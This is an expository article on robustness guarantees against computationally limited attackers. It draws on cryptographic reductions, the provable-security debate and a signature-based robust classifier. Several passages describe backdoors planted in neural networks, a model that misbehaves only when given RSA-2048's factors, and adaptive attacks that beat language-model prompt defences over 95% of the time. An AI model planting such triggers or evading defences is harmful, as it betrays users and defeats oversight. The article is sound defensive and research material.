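# Safety guarantees that assume a computationally limited attacker

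## What a guarantee against a limited attacker says

A robustness guarantee is a claim about how an AI system will behave when somebody tries to make it fail. Under the strongest guarantees, no input within stated limits makes the system fail. Under weaker ones, such inputs may exist, but an attacker of a stated kind, with stated resources, will not find one. Cryptography has relied on the weaker kind for decades. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that someone with unlimited computing power can break every method of encrypting a long message with a much shorter key. People still use such methods for banking because nobody has unlimited computing power. It is much less settled whether an AI system can rely on the same sort of claim, and the answer depends heavily on the exact claim.

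Most of the theory was developed for classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within allowed limits, to make the classifier mislabel it. Without limits, anyone could change the label by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. For strings of bits, a common choice is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ, so a budget of ten lets the attacker flip up to ten bits. Attacks on chatbots often have no perturbation budget, because a user can type anything.

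### Existing and being found

If a system handles every input correctly except one, and the other inputs give no clue to which one it is, an attacker can do no better than try inputs one after another. If there are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion, a machine that makes a billion tests a second can test them all in just over 18 minutes. If there are 2¹²⁸, the same machine needs about 10²² years, and a billion such machines would still need about ten trillion years, several hundred times the age of the universe.

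Each of these systems has exactly one bad input, so the claim that no bad input exists is false for both. The claim that nobody will find the bad input by testing is worthless for the smaller system, but about as safe as any claim in engineering for the larger one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of attacks on language-model defences, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction. They accept a defence that could be beaten only with computation beyond the reach of current technology, but not one that a cluster of graphics processors can beat in a day.

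The example works only because the attacker has no information about which input is bad. If the system kept its bad input in a readable list, anyone with the code could look it up, and 2¹²⁸ would offer no protection. But a flaw can also be out of reach for someone who fully understands the code. In a thought experiment that AI safety researchers have discussed for years, a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that its makers chose to be hard to factor. Everyone can see the condition, but triggering it in a test requires factoring the number. The model's safety therefore depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves a stated problem.

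Much early theory about adversarial examples proved only that they exist. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) reviews several such results. If the inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings and the classifier already makes some mistakes, almost every input is within about √n bit flips of a misclassified one. For a million-bit string, that is about a thousand flips. The proofs don't show how to choose which bits to flip, and there are more than 10³⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose a thousand, so an attacker can't try them all. Whether a more efficient attack can succeed depends on the learning problem.

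### The security game

Garg and colleagues use a security game, a concept from cryptography, to define precisely what "will not find one" means. The game is a fixed procedure with two players, an attacker and a challenger who represents the defender.

1. The challenger draws training examples at random and trains a classifier on them.
2. The challenger draws one fresh test input with its correct label and hands both to the attacker.
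3. The attacker, who may try the classifier on inputs of their choice and draw further examples from the same source, returns an input, changed or unchanged.

The classifier either gives a label or raises an alarm to signal that it suspects tampering. An attacker who returns a changed input wins if the change stays within the budget, the label is wrong and no alarm goes off. An attacker who returns the input unchanged wins if the classifier gives anything other than the correct label, including an alarm. If alarms on unchanged inputs didn't count as mistakes, a classifier that always raised the alarm would get a perfect score.

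An output is "wrong" here if it differs from the label of the original input. Some researchers instead compare the output with the true label of the changed input. Garg and colleagues note that the two definitions agree when small changes don't affect the true label, as with ordinary photographs.

The attacker in step 3 has oracle access to the classifier, which means it can submit inputs, called queries, and see the outputs, but learns nothing else about the classifier's internals. Attackers of real systems may have more access or less. Nasr and colleagues separate three levels: full access to the model's parameters and internal states, access to outputs and the scores the model gives each option, and access to only the final text or label. A guarantee proved for oracle access may not hold if someone leaks the parameters.

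Each attacker wins the game with some probability, taken over the random draws and any coins the attacker flips. Garg and colleagues define the adversarial risk against a class of attackers 𝒜 as the best of these probabilities:

AdvRisk(𝒜) = sup { Pr[A wins] : A in 𝒜 }

The supremum, "sup", is the maximum when the class has a best attacker. If the class contains only an attacker who never changes anything, adversarial risk is the ordinary error rate. Adding attackers to the class can raise the risk but never lower it. The claim "this classifier has an adversarial risk of 3%" is therefore incomplete without the class and the budget.

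If the hidden flaw is placed at random among N inputs, and the budget is large enough to reach any of them, an attacker who may make q tests wins with probability about q/N. A million of the machines described above, running for 38 years, make about 2⁸⁰ tests. With 2¹²⁸ inputs, that gives a winning probability of 2⁻⁴⁸, less than four in a quadrillion. An attacker without limits wins against the same system with probability 1.

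In the game, the attacker is fixed before the model and test input are drawn at random. This order matters because, for any fixed model and test input with a bad neighbour, there is a one-line program that prints that neighbour instantly. Even if nobody knows which program it is, its existence makes the claim "no fast program outputs the bad input" false. Fixing the attacker first avoids this problem, since a program with one built-in answer will nearly always have the wrong one. However, the guarantee then covers only typical draws. It applies to a particular model in a data centre only to the extent that the model and its inputs resemble the draws in the game.

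### Six classes of attacker

An attacker with unlimited computation finds a bad input whenever one exists within the budget. Adversarial risk against this attacker is therefore the share of cases where the classifier is already wrong or such an input exists. Guarantees against such an attacker are called information-theoretic, and methods such as randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, aim to provide them.

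A polynomial-time attacker is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size n, such as n² or n³. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight but squares 2ⁿ. Theorists usually also let the attacker make random choices. They call the attacker's chance of success negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰⁰ isn't. This definition suits polynomial-time attackers because they can repeat an attack only a polynomial number of times, which keeps a negligible chance of success negligible.

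Garg and colleagues use these definitions to call a learning algorithm computationally robust with risk R if, for every polynomial limit on the attacker's size, the adversarial risk is at most R plus a negligible amount. This definition describes what happens as n grows, so it gives no numerical bound for a deployed model, which has one fixed size. For example, 2⁴⁰ and 2¹²⁸ are both values of 2ⁿ, but only 2¹²⁸ was large enough to keep the flaw hidden. Garg and colleagues point out that the bound can instead be stated in concrete figures for attackers of a given size.

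Fairly natural networks can have flaws that an unlimited attacker can find but a polynomial-time attacker is believed unable to. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks whose first layer compresses the input, a list of n whole numbers, to m numbers by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix. The later layers can compute anything that doesn't stretch or shrink distances too much. Such a network maps some pairs of different inputs to almost the same output, which is a problem for any use that needs to tell them apart. In the basic version of the problem, and leaving constants aside, there are pairs whose outputs differ by about 2^(−n/m) on a suitable scale, while the best known polynomial-time method finds pairs that differ by about √(m/n). With hundredfold compression, these gaps are roughly 10⁻³⁰ and 0.1. If certain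 problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time attacker can get anywhere near the closest pairs, although exhaustive search would find them.

An attacker's knowledge can matter as much as its computing power. A dishonest trainer can choose a secret list z of +1s and −1s first and then draw the random matrix so that it nearly cancels z. Adding z to any input then gives a second input for which the network's output is nearly the same. The trainer can therefore find a bad pair with one addition, while everyone else faces the lattice problem, even if they have all the weights. An earlier paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), had a related result for ordinary adversarial examples. It showed that a trainer can arrange for every input to have a close, misclassified neighbour that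 can be found with a secret key. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the earlier work never examined whether an outsider could find equally good examples without the key. They report that in one of its constructions, an outsider can do better than the key holder. A guarantee over the whole class of attackers has to cover every way of finding a bad input.

First-order attackers form a narrower class. They search using only the model's outputs and its gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. This class seemed natural when research focused on image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues recount that gradient procedures needing little computation broke defences there far more reliably than any human could. The same procedures are unreliable on language models, because text comes in discrete pieces and a small change of wording can shift the output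 unpredictably. A guarantee against first-order attackers does not cover someone who rephrases the request, which takes almost no effort.

Other guarantees assume a limit on the attacker's queries but not on computing time. They suit a company that can monitor its users and cut them off. One well-known automated attack on language models, as Nasr and colleagues describe it, tunes a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) over 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. A service that closed each account after 1,000 queries would stop this attack from a single account, but not from an attacker with 256 accounts or their own copy of the model.

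There is no agreed mathematical definition of the class of human attackers or the class of AI systems, so evidence about them comes from experiments. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that use extra prompting to keep a language model on its user's task. A benchmark's fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. A search in which a language model proposed variations on attacks and adapted them to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human participants in a competition with over 500 entrants also got through both defences hundreds of times. The 1% figure applies to the class of attackers who choose their inputs in advance. The 95% figure is a lower bound for a larger class. Experiments can give only lower bounds, because a stronger attacker may not have been tested, so an upper bound requires a proof.

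In principle, the class of polynomial-time attackers includes ingenious people and very capable AI systems. An AI system on ordinary computers is a program, so it belongs to the class if its running time stays within a polynomial bound. A person with a laptop also belongs, on the fairly mild assumption that brains do nothing an ordinary computer would need exponentially long to imitate. Quantum computers may fall outside the class, since they may quickly solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot solve quickly. The supremum in the definition of adversarial risk ranges over every program in the class, including those nobody has written yet, so it already covers any better program that a cleverer attacker in the class might find.

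Intelligence therefore cannot defeat a true theorem about all polynomial-time attackers. A gifted attacker may have more skill, make more tries or know better algorithms than a dull one, and each advantage affects a different part of a guarantee. Skill lets an attacker go beyond a narrow class of attacks such as gradient search. More tries raise q in q/N, which matters little when N is 2¹²⁸ but can break the guarantee when N is 2⁴⁰. Better algorithms could make the hardness assumption false. If somebody found a fast method for the lattice problems behind the result of Bogdanov and colleagues, the theorem would still be valid as a conditional statement, but its condition would be false, so the proof would no longer show that the colliding pairs are infeasible to find.

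## How cryptography justifies assuming a limited attacker

Cryptographers have good reasons to accept conditional theorems of this kind, even though nobody has proved the conditions. The reasons are easiest to see in encryption, where one method is secure against an unlimited attacker but a far more convenient one is secure only against a limited attacker.

### The one-time pad and the short key

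The one-time pad encrypts a message of n bits with a key of n random bits. The sender compares the two position by position and writes 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. This operation is called exclusive-or, written ⊕. With the message 1011 and the key 0110, the encrypted message is 1101. The receiver, who has the same key, applies the same operation to 1101 and gets 1011 back.

An eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns only that the message has four bits. Each of the 16 possible messages encrypts to 1101 under exactly one key, and all 16 keys are equally likely. More computing power doesn't help, because 1101 carries no information about which of the 16 messages was sent.

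The one-time pad needs a key as long as the message, and a new key for every message. Kobeissi (2025) shows in the lecture slides *Provable Security & Computational Cryptography* that if the sender uses a key twice, combining the two encrypted messages cancels the key and leaves M₁ ⊕ M₂, so anyone who can guess one message can read the other. Two people who want to exchange a terabyte privately must first share a terabyte of random bits by some other secure route.

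A pseudorandom generator removes most of this burden. It is a fixed program G that stretches a short random seed s, of perhaps 128 bits, into a much longer string G(s). The sender uses G(s) as the pad, so the encrypted message is G(s) ⊕ M, and the two people only need to share the seed.

An unlimited attacker can break this scheme by decrypting with each of the 2¹²⁸ seeds and keeping whatever makes sense. If the message has 1,000 bits, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong message fits the encrypted text under some seed is at most 2⁻⁸⁷², so the attacker can nearly always tell a true candidate from a false one. The scheme is useful only if a limited attacker can't do anything comparable, which a reduction is meant to show.

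### How a reduction works

The assumption concerns the generator alone. In the definition that Naor (2003), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, uses, G is (t, ε)-pseudorandom if no test running in time t can tell its output from truly random bits with an advantage greater than ε. The advantage of a test D is the difference between how often it answers "generator" on the two kinds of string:

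| Pr[D(G(s)) = "generator"] − Pr[D(r) = "generator"] |

Here s is a random seed and r is a random string as long as G(s).

The claim about encryption uses a separate game. The attacker names two messages of equal length, M₀ and M₁. The challenger draws a seed, flips a coin to choose one of the messages, and gives the attacker the encryption of that message. The attacker then guesses which message it was. Blind guessing is right half the time. Suppose some attacker is right with probability ½ + δ.

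Anyone with this attacker can build a test for the generator. The test takes a string w of unknown origin and has three steps.

1. Run the attacker until it names M₀ and M₁.
2. Flip a coin to choose one of them, combine it with w by exclusive-or, and give the attacker the result.
3. Answer "generator" if the attacker guesses the message correctly, and "random" if it doesn't.

If w came from G, the attacker is playing the original game, so it guesses the coin correctly with probability ½ + δ. If w is truly random, the encryption is a one-time pad, so the attacker has no information about the coin and guesses correctly with probability ½, however much it computes. The test's advantage is therefore δ, and its running time is the attacker's plus a little for the exclusive-ors.

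An attacker who guessed right 51% of the time could be turned into a test with an advantage of 0.01. If G is pseudorandom for a much smaller ε, no attacker with about the same running time can guess right even 51% of the time. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker works, because step 1 can use any method.

The argument doesn't prove that G is pseudorandom. A proof that a pseudorandom generator exists would also settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open problem. According to Naor, a security proof generally establishes that either the system is secure or the assumption is false.

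### Counting the loss

Kobeissi's slides show how much a result about polynomial-time attackers leaves out. AES, a standard cipher, comes with 128-bit or 256-bit keys, and the asymptotic result is the same for both, although the best known attacks take about 2¹²⁶·¹ and 2²⁵⁴·⁴ operations respectively. Someone choosing a key length needs a concrete security statement, which gives specific numbers, such as "any attack with at most 2⁸⁰ effort succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁶⁴".

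A reduction with numbers in it can turn out weaker than it looked. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, describe the loss as follows. Suppose an attack takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction turns it into a method that solves the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The tightness gap is

(T′/ε′) ÷ (T/ε)

The gap is the factor by which work per success grows when the proof turns an attack into a solution to the hard problem. For the encryption scheme above, the gap is close to 1. If the gap is 2⁴⁰ and solving the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ operations, the theorem excludes only attacks that take fewer than 2⁸⁸ operations.

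By Kobeissi's figures, computers mining Bitcoin performed about 2⁹³·⁶ hash computations in a single year. At that rate, they would perform 2⁸⁸ in just over a week, but 2¹²⁸ would take about 23 billion years. A theorem with an 88-bit guarantee gives no protection against an attack that takes 2⁸⁸ operations, though such an attack may not exist. A defender who wants the full 128 bits from the theorem has to choose a problem that takes 2¹⁶⁸ operations to solve, and Koblitz and Menezes complain that standards bodies rarely make this adjustment.

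Losses of this size come from ordinary steps in a proof. In the signature scheme Full Domain Hash, the signer hashes a message, scrambling it to a fixed-length value, and applies a secret function to the result. The reduction has to hide the hard problem in one of the hash values that the attacker requests, and it succeeds only if the attacker happens to forge a signature on the message with that hash value. The loss is roughly the number of requests. Since an attacker can compute 2⁴⁰ hashes at home, a loss of 2⁴⁰ is realistic. For the version based on RSA, a system related to factoring, a later proof reduced the loss to the number of signatures the attacker obtains from the signer, which the signer can limit.

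Sometimes a scheme really does lack the security that its proof fails to guarantee. MQDSS, a signature scheme entered in a US government competition for quantum-resistant standards, had an asymptotic reduction from the problem of solving systems of quadratic equations. Its designers chose key sizes based on the fastest known attacks on that problem and claimed 128 bits of security. In 2019, Kales and Zaverucha found a way to forge a signature in 2⁹⁵ operations. Their attack takes exponential time, so it doesn't contradict the reduction.

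Koblitz and Menezes also describe a generator whose asymptotic security theorem was taken to justify outputting nine bits per step with a 768-bit key. When Koblitz and Menezes put those numbers into one of the best concrete versions of the theorem, the upper limit on the attacker's running time was negative, so the theorem guaranteed no security for those parameters.

### Where the confidence comes from

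A computational guarantee is worth having when it rests on a short, explicit hardness assumption that people have publicly tried to break for years, and a reduction shows that breaking the system would break that assumption. It also requires a defender who draws the hard instance at random and can lengthen the key.

Even if P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast general method, the instances that people actually meet could still be easy. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) presents this point through a game that Yuri Gurevich described in 1989, in which an efficient challenger draws a problem and a solver tries to solve it. Cryptography needs the defender, as challenger, to reliably draw problems that the solver cannot solve.

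How hard a number is to factor depends on how it was chosen. Half of all whole numbers are even, and most 617-digit numbers have a small factor that a computer finds at once. RSA-2048 has no small factors because it was made by multiplying two very large primes. Naor's version of the factoring assumption therefore specifies that p and q are random n-bit primes, and that no algorithm running in time t recovers them from their product with probability greater than ε.

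For a few problems, mathematicians can prove that random instances are about as hard as the worst ones. In the discrete logarithm problem, the solver gets numbers g and h and must find x such that gˣ = h, in a system of arithmetic where the powers of g wrap around. Someone with a program that solves random instances can solve any instance by picking a random r, running the program on h·gʳ to get x + r, and subtracting r. Lattice problems have a similar but much less direct theorem. Koblitz and Menezes cite an analysis of it for reasonable key sizes that found a tightness gap of 2⁵⁰⁴, so the theorem gives no usable numerical guarantee at those sizes.

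Lengthening the key helps because it adds far more work for the attacker than for the user. AES takes 10 rounds of scrambling with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, so the user does about 40% more work, while an attacker who tries every key does 2¹²⁸ times as much.

Failed public attempts to solve a problem are the only direct evidence that it is hard. Cryptographers have attacked AES since the late 1990s, and their best attack on 128-bit keys is less than four times faster than trying every key. Newer assumptions have often proved weaker than claimed. Koblitz and Menezes list a public-key scheme that was based on a new problem about quadratic equations and claimed at least 80 bits of security. Attackers recovered the secret key in 5 minutes for one proposed size and 30 minutes for another. They broke a different scheme, designed for 128 bits of security, in seconds.

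A problem can also stay unsolved for years because nobody is trying to solve it. Koblitz and Menezes point out that solving an obscure problem may not break the system built on it, because most reductions show only that breaking the system would solve the problem. The designers can then publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem, and the person who solved the first one has little to show for the work.

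### Assumptions that a challenge can refute

Naor's paper opens with a cryptographer, Alice, who has invented a signature scheme. Her colleague Bob asks what assumption it needs. Her answer amounts to saying that its signatures are hard to forge, and Bob can't see how this differs from assuming that the scheme is secure. To separate good assumptions from circular ones, Naor asks how somebody could show that an assumption is false. Ideally, its supporters would publish a puzzle that could be solved if the assumption were false, and anyone could check a proposed solution.

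He sorts assumptions by how much computation it takes to make the puzzle and check the answer. Here ε is the success probability that the assumption rules out.

- For an efficiently falsifiable assumption, both costs grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε, along with the size of the problem.
- For a falsifiable one, they may grow with 1/ε itself. If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, the logarithm is 40 and 1/ε is about a trillion.
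- For a somewhat falsifiable one, the checker may even have to run the challenger's opponent, a program that claims to break the assumption, and watch whether it succeeds.

Factoring belongs in the top group, but showing this takes some care. If only a trillionth of the products are easy to factor, the assumption may be false for a small enough ε, yet a single published number would almost certainly be hard to factor. Naor proposes publishing a hash function and a target value, and accepting the factors of any suitable number that hashes to the target. Enough numbers qualify that at least one is probably easy to factor.

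Some assumptions fit none of the groups. One holds that any program that outputs a certain pair of numbers must "know" a secret exponent, meaning that another program could produce the exponent as well. Refuting it would require showing that no such second program exists, which can't be done with a puzzle.

The security game for classifiers, from the previous section, can meet Naor's weakest standard. If the challenger can do its part efficiently, it can play repeatedly against a proposed attacker and count the wins. A fixed puzzle would not be an adequate test, because the attacker chooses queries during the game. Many cryptographers now call an assumption falsifiable if an efficient challenger can run the game and recognise a win, and this game also meets that definition.

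Running the formal game could take a lot of computation. Showing that the true risk exceeds the claimed risk by one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 plays, and each play starts by training a new classifier. For a chatbot, the game also has no efficient challenger if an attacker wins by obtaining a harmful answer and only a panel of people can decide what counts as harmful. A developer can substitute an automated grader, but the guarantee then covers only answers the grader labels harmful.

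An assumption can be falsifiable and still circular. "Nobody can find adversarial examples for this classifier" is falsifiable in the game, but it is useless as an assumption behind the classifier's security because it restates the conclusion. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, propose the further rule that an assumption should be independent of the system it supports. They wrote when new assumptions were multiplying, many of them complicated and hard to separate from the schemes that used them. Mathematicians learn something new about factoring when someone breaks a scheme whose security proof relies on the hardness of factoring, but if the scheme's only assumption was its own security, they learn only that it was insecure.

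### The dispute over provable security

Cryptographers have argued, at times bitterly, about how much the proofs add. Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began the quarrel. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to security and frequently leads to confusing papers. Their complaints include loose reductions, models that leave out what real attackers do, and proofs that are wrong.

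Bluetooth pairing is their best example of a bad model. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point (x, y) on an elliptic curve. Both screens then show a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann broke every implementation of it. The six digits depended on the x-coordinates but not the y-coordinates, so someone intercepting the messages could change each y to zero without affecting the match. In a quarter of attempts, both devices ended up with the key 0. Lindell's proof had treated each point as a single object, so in the protocol it modeled, the check covered both coordinates and would have caught the change.

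Koblitz and Menezes list ten major security proofs that were wrong, seven of which appeared at the field's two most prestigious conferences. The encryption method OCB2 was published with a security proof in 2004, became an international standard in 2009, and was broken by practical attacks in 2018. Koblitz and Menezes blame a culture of conference deadlines, in which proofs go into appendices that reviewers don't have to read.

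One of Koblitz and Menezes's objections concerns which attackers a guarantee covers. In 2006, Mihir Bellare published a reduction for a relative of HMAC, a common method of checking who sent a message. He concluded that, with the hash function SHA-1 and messages of up to about a million blocks, it was secure up to roughly 2⁶⁰ queries. His reduction used a pair of messages that exists but that nobody knows how to find. Koblitz and Menezes replied that the hardness assumption must then also hold against attackers who have strings nobody can find, and that against these attackers the guarantee holds for at most 2³⁰ queries. Bellare answered that concrete security had always included such attackers and that he hadn't expected readers who didn't know this. The problem has the same source as the one in the previous section, where a one-line program prints a bad input nobody knows.

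Theorists responded angrily to the general attack. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called its claims "utterly wrong" and attributed them to philosophical mistakes and a misunderstanding of 25 years of research. The essay opens with an engineer's remark that a lasting building needs foundations, even if a cabin doesn't. Koblitz repeated the criticism in a mathematical society's magazine in 2007. In *My take on the Koblitz affair*, Aaronson (2007) counted four computer scientists who had already replied and recommended a paper by Ivan Damgård as the best introduction to the controversy.

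The two sides disagree less about the substance than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs force designers to be precise, rule out whole families of attacks and sometimes reveal a weakness when an attempted proof fails. They agree with Jonathan Katz, who replied to them, that rejecting proofs for falling short of pure mathematics would be "snobbery at its purest". They want cryptographers to call proofs arguments instead. The Bluetooth case partly supports defenders of proofs, since the attack used the feature that the proof had left out, and a careful comparison would have revealed it. However, no one published that comparison for nine years, while manufacturers shipped billions of devices. A proof is probably most useful as a short list of places where an attack could still succeed: the assumption, the model, the tightness gap or an error of reasoning.

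### SIKE

A 2022 attack on SIKE succeeded in the first of those places. SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over an open line, and its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers. It grew out of a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo. Each side's secret is an isogeny, a special kind of map from one elliptic curve to another. The two curves are public, and recovering the map from them appears to be very hard. Each side also published where its secret map sent certain points, so that both could arrive at the same key.

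SIKE's security proof showed that, in an idealised model of hash functions, anyone who could break SIKE could also solve the underlying isogeny problem, with the extra points included. In July 2022, the US standards agency NIST kept SIKE in its competition for quantum-resistant encryption. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered the secret key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. The designers had meant that version to be as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. The attack used the extra points and a theorem about elliptic curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997.

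The reduction is still correct, but the problem it assumed to be hard turned out to be easy. Longer keys did not make the scheme secure, because the attack's running time grows so slowly with key length that even the largest version was broken in under a day. The attack does not solve the more basic problem of finding an isogeny without the extra points.

SIKE had an explicit assumption, a reduction, random instances of adjustable size and eleven years of public study, and it was still broken. Meeting the four conditions therefore makes failure less likely but doesn't rule it out. Eleven years is also short compared with the study of factoring, which cryptographers have attacked in earnest since the 1970s. There were warnings too, since by 2021 the list of broken assumptions kept by Koblitz and Menezes included two close relatives of SIKE's. One came from a 2014 signature scheme and was broken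 in 2019, and the other came from a 2020 paper and was broken a year later. SIKE's failure was at least unmistakable, because anyone could run the attack and check the recovered key, and it ended SIKE's prospects of becoming a standard.

### Putting the conditions to a machine-learning guarantee

A claim that no limited attacker will make an AI system fail should be able to answer the same four questions.

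1. **Which problem has to be hard?** It should be possible to study the problem without ever having heard of the system. For the compressing networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, it is a lattice problem. For an image classifier trained to resist attacks, usually the only candidate is the problem of fooling that classifier.
2. **Does every successful attack solve that problem, and at what loss?** A list of attacks that failed can't replace a reduction, because it covers only the attacks on the list.
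3. **Who draws the instance, and can they make it harder?** A classifier's errors lie wherever the training data and procedure happen to leave them. Nobody draws them from a distribution of hard problems, and no known setting makes them 2¹²⁸ times harder to find for 40% more work.
4. **Who has tried to solve the problem, and for how long?** A few weeks of testing by a defence's own designers is weak evidence. The longer public record that Nasr and colleagues describe for image classifiers is mostly one of defences failing.

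A defender who relies on ordinary training has no good answer to the third question, and more testing won't provide one. The defender has to build the difficulty into the system. Garg and colleagues did this by attaching digital signatures to a classifier's inputs, so that an attacker who changes an input must also forge a signature.

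## A classifier that is robust only against efficient attackers

Garg and colleagues start with any classifier that does well on ordinary inputs but can be fooled by small changes to them, and build a new task and classifier around it. An attacker with unlimited computing power can still fool the new classifier with small changes, but a polynomial-time attacker can't. The construction uses digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it.

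A signature scheme consists of three programs. The first generates a secret signing key sk and a verification key vk, which the signer can publish. The second takes sk and a message and produces a signature, which is a string of bits. The third takes vk, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects the signature. It always accepts genuine signatures. For this construction, the scheme is secure if a polynomial-time attacker who has vk and one signed message has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a different message. An unlimited attacker can always forge a signature by trying every string until the third program accepts. In 1990, John Rompel proved that secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

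### Signing every input

Suppose a base classifier h labels images. It gets 2% of ordinary images wrong, and for 90% of images, some set of 20 bit flips fools it. In the simplest design, whoever supplies the images signs each image x and attaches the signature σ. The new classifier first checks σ with the verification key. If σ is valid, the classifier outputs h(x), and otherwise it raises an alarm.

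An attacker gains nothing by replacing σ with another valid signature on the same image, because the classifier still outputs h(x). To change the image, the attacker needs a signature on the changed version, which a polynomial-time attacker can't forge. An unlimited attacker can choose 20 flips that fool h and find a matching signature by exhaustive search, so the classifier outputs the wrong label.

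This design fails as a learning problem because the classifier needs vk, and in the standard definition a learner receives only labelled examples. Garg and colleagues point out that if a learner could receive extra information, someone could simply give it a robust classifier, making the task trivial. The design also prevents the public from drawing examples. A program that draws them has to sign them, so it contains sk, and publishing it would let attackers sign whatever they like.

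### A fresh key for every input

Garg and colleagues solve both problems by generating a new key pair for each example. The sampling program signs the image, discards sk and attaches vk to the input. Anyone can now draw examples, which contain everything the learner needs.

However, the attacker can now also generate a key pair, sign a changed image with it and replace the original vk. Replacing a 256-bit key takes at most 256 bit flips. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues store the key in an error-correcting code, a longer string [vk] from which a decoder can recover the key even if someone has changed up to a certain share of the bits. Good codes spread each bit of the key over the whole string, so the encodings of any two different keys, even similar ones, differ in a large share of positions.

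The complete input is (x, σ, [vk]), and the new classifier h′ works as follows:

h′(x, σ, [vk]) = h(x) if σ is a valid signature on x under the decoded key, and an alarm otherwise.

The guarantee still holds if someone leaks h′ and the attacker can read its code and all its parameters, because h′ contains no secrets. The only secret was a signing key, which the sampling program used once and discarded.

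### Turning an attack into a forgery

Theorem 8 of Garg et al. makes the difference between the two kinds of attacker precise. Let α be the error rate of h on ordinary inputs, n the length of [vk], e the share of errors the code tolerates, and ℓ the length of a signature.

- If a polynomial-time attacker may flip at most e·n bits, the adversarial risk of h′ is at most α plus a negligible amount.
- If an unlimited attacker may flip b + ℓ bits, the adversarial risk of h′ is at least as high as that of h against an unlimited attacker who may flip b bits.

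The attack above proves the statement about unlimited attackers, since it uses b flips to change the image and at most ℓ flips to replace the signature. For polynomial-time attackers, the proof is a reduction that turns any successful attacker into a forger, a program that breaks the signature scheme.

1. The forger draws an image x with its label y and requests a signature on x. It receives the signature σ and the verification key vk, but not the signing key.
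2. It encodes vk and gives the attacker the input (x, σ, [vk]) with the label y. The attacker may also want to query the classifier or draw more examples. The forger can provide both, because the classifier has no secrets and every example has its own key.
3. The attacker returns a changed input containing an image x′ and a signature σ′. The forger outputs x′ and σ′.

Suppose the attacker has won. It stayed within e·n flips, so the decoder still recovers vk. The classifier raised no alarm, so σ′ is a valid signature on x′ under vk. If x′ differs from x, the attacker has forged a signature on a new message, which happens with negligible probability. If x′ = x, the classifier output h(x), which is wrong with probability α. The attacker's chance of winning is therefore at most α plus the chance of a forgery.

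This reduction loses almost nothing, because every win beyond the base error rate becomes a forgery and the forger takes only slightly longer than the attacker. If no attack with 2⁸⁰ effort forges a signature with probability above 2⁻⁶⁴, no attacker with about the same effort can push the adversarial risk above α + 2⁻⁶⁴. The hard problem also exists independently of the classifier, and a defender can make it harder by choosing longer keys.

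### The gap in numbers

Suppose the encoded key has 100,000 bits, the code tolerates errors in 5% of them, and a signature has 512 bits, as in the widely used scheme Ed25519. The unlimited attacker can fool the classifier on 90% of inputs with at most 20 flips in the image and 512 in the signature, a total of 532. Unless it forges a signature, which it has only a tiny chance of doing, an efficient attacker needs more than 5,000 flips to fool the classifier on more than the 2% of inputs that h already got wrong.

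The gap exists only if the signature is much shorter than the encoded key. A large quantum computer could forge Ed25519 signatures, so a cautious defender might use ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. Its signatures have at least 19,360 bits. This raises the upper limit on the flips an unlimited attacker needs to 19,380, well above the 5,000 that the code tolerates, so the theorem no longer shows a gap. To restore it, the defender would need an encoded key of more than 387,600 bits. In the asymptotic version, Garg and colleagues keep the signatures short by assuming one-way functions that take exponential time to invert, a stronger assumption than Rompel's.

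Most of the input in this example may have nothing to do with the image. A black-and-white picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, has only 784 bits. An attacker with 5,000 flips could replace a 3 with an 8, and h′ would raise an alarm, as it would if a single pixel changed by accident. The security game counts both alarms as successes for the defender, but in a service that needs to keep working, they let anyone who can flip one bit block an input.

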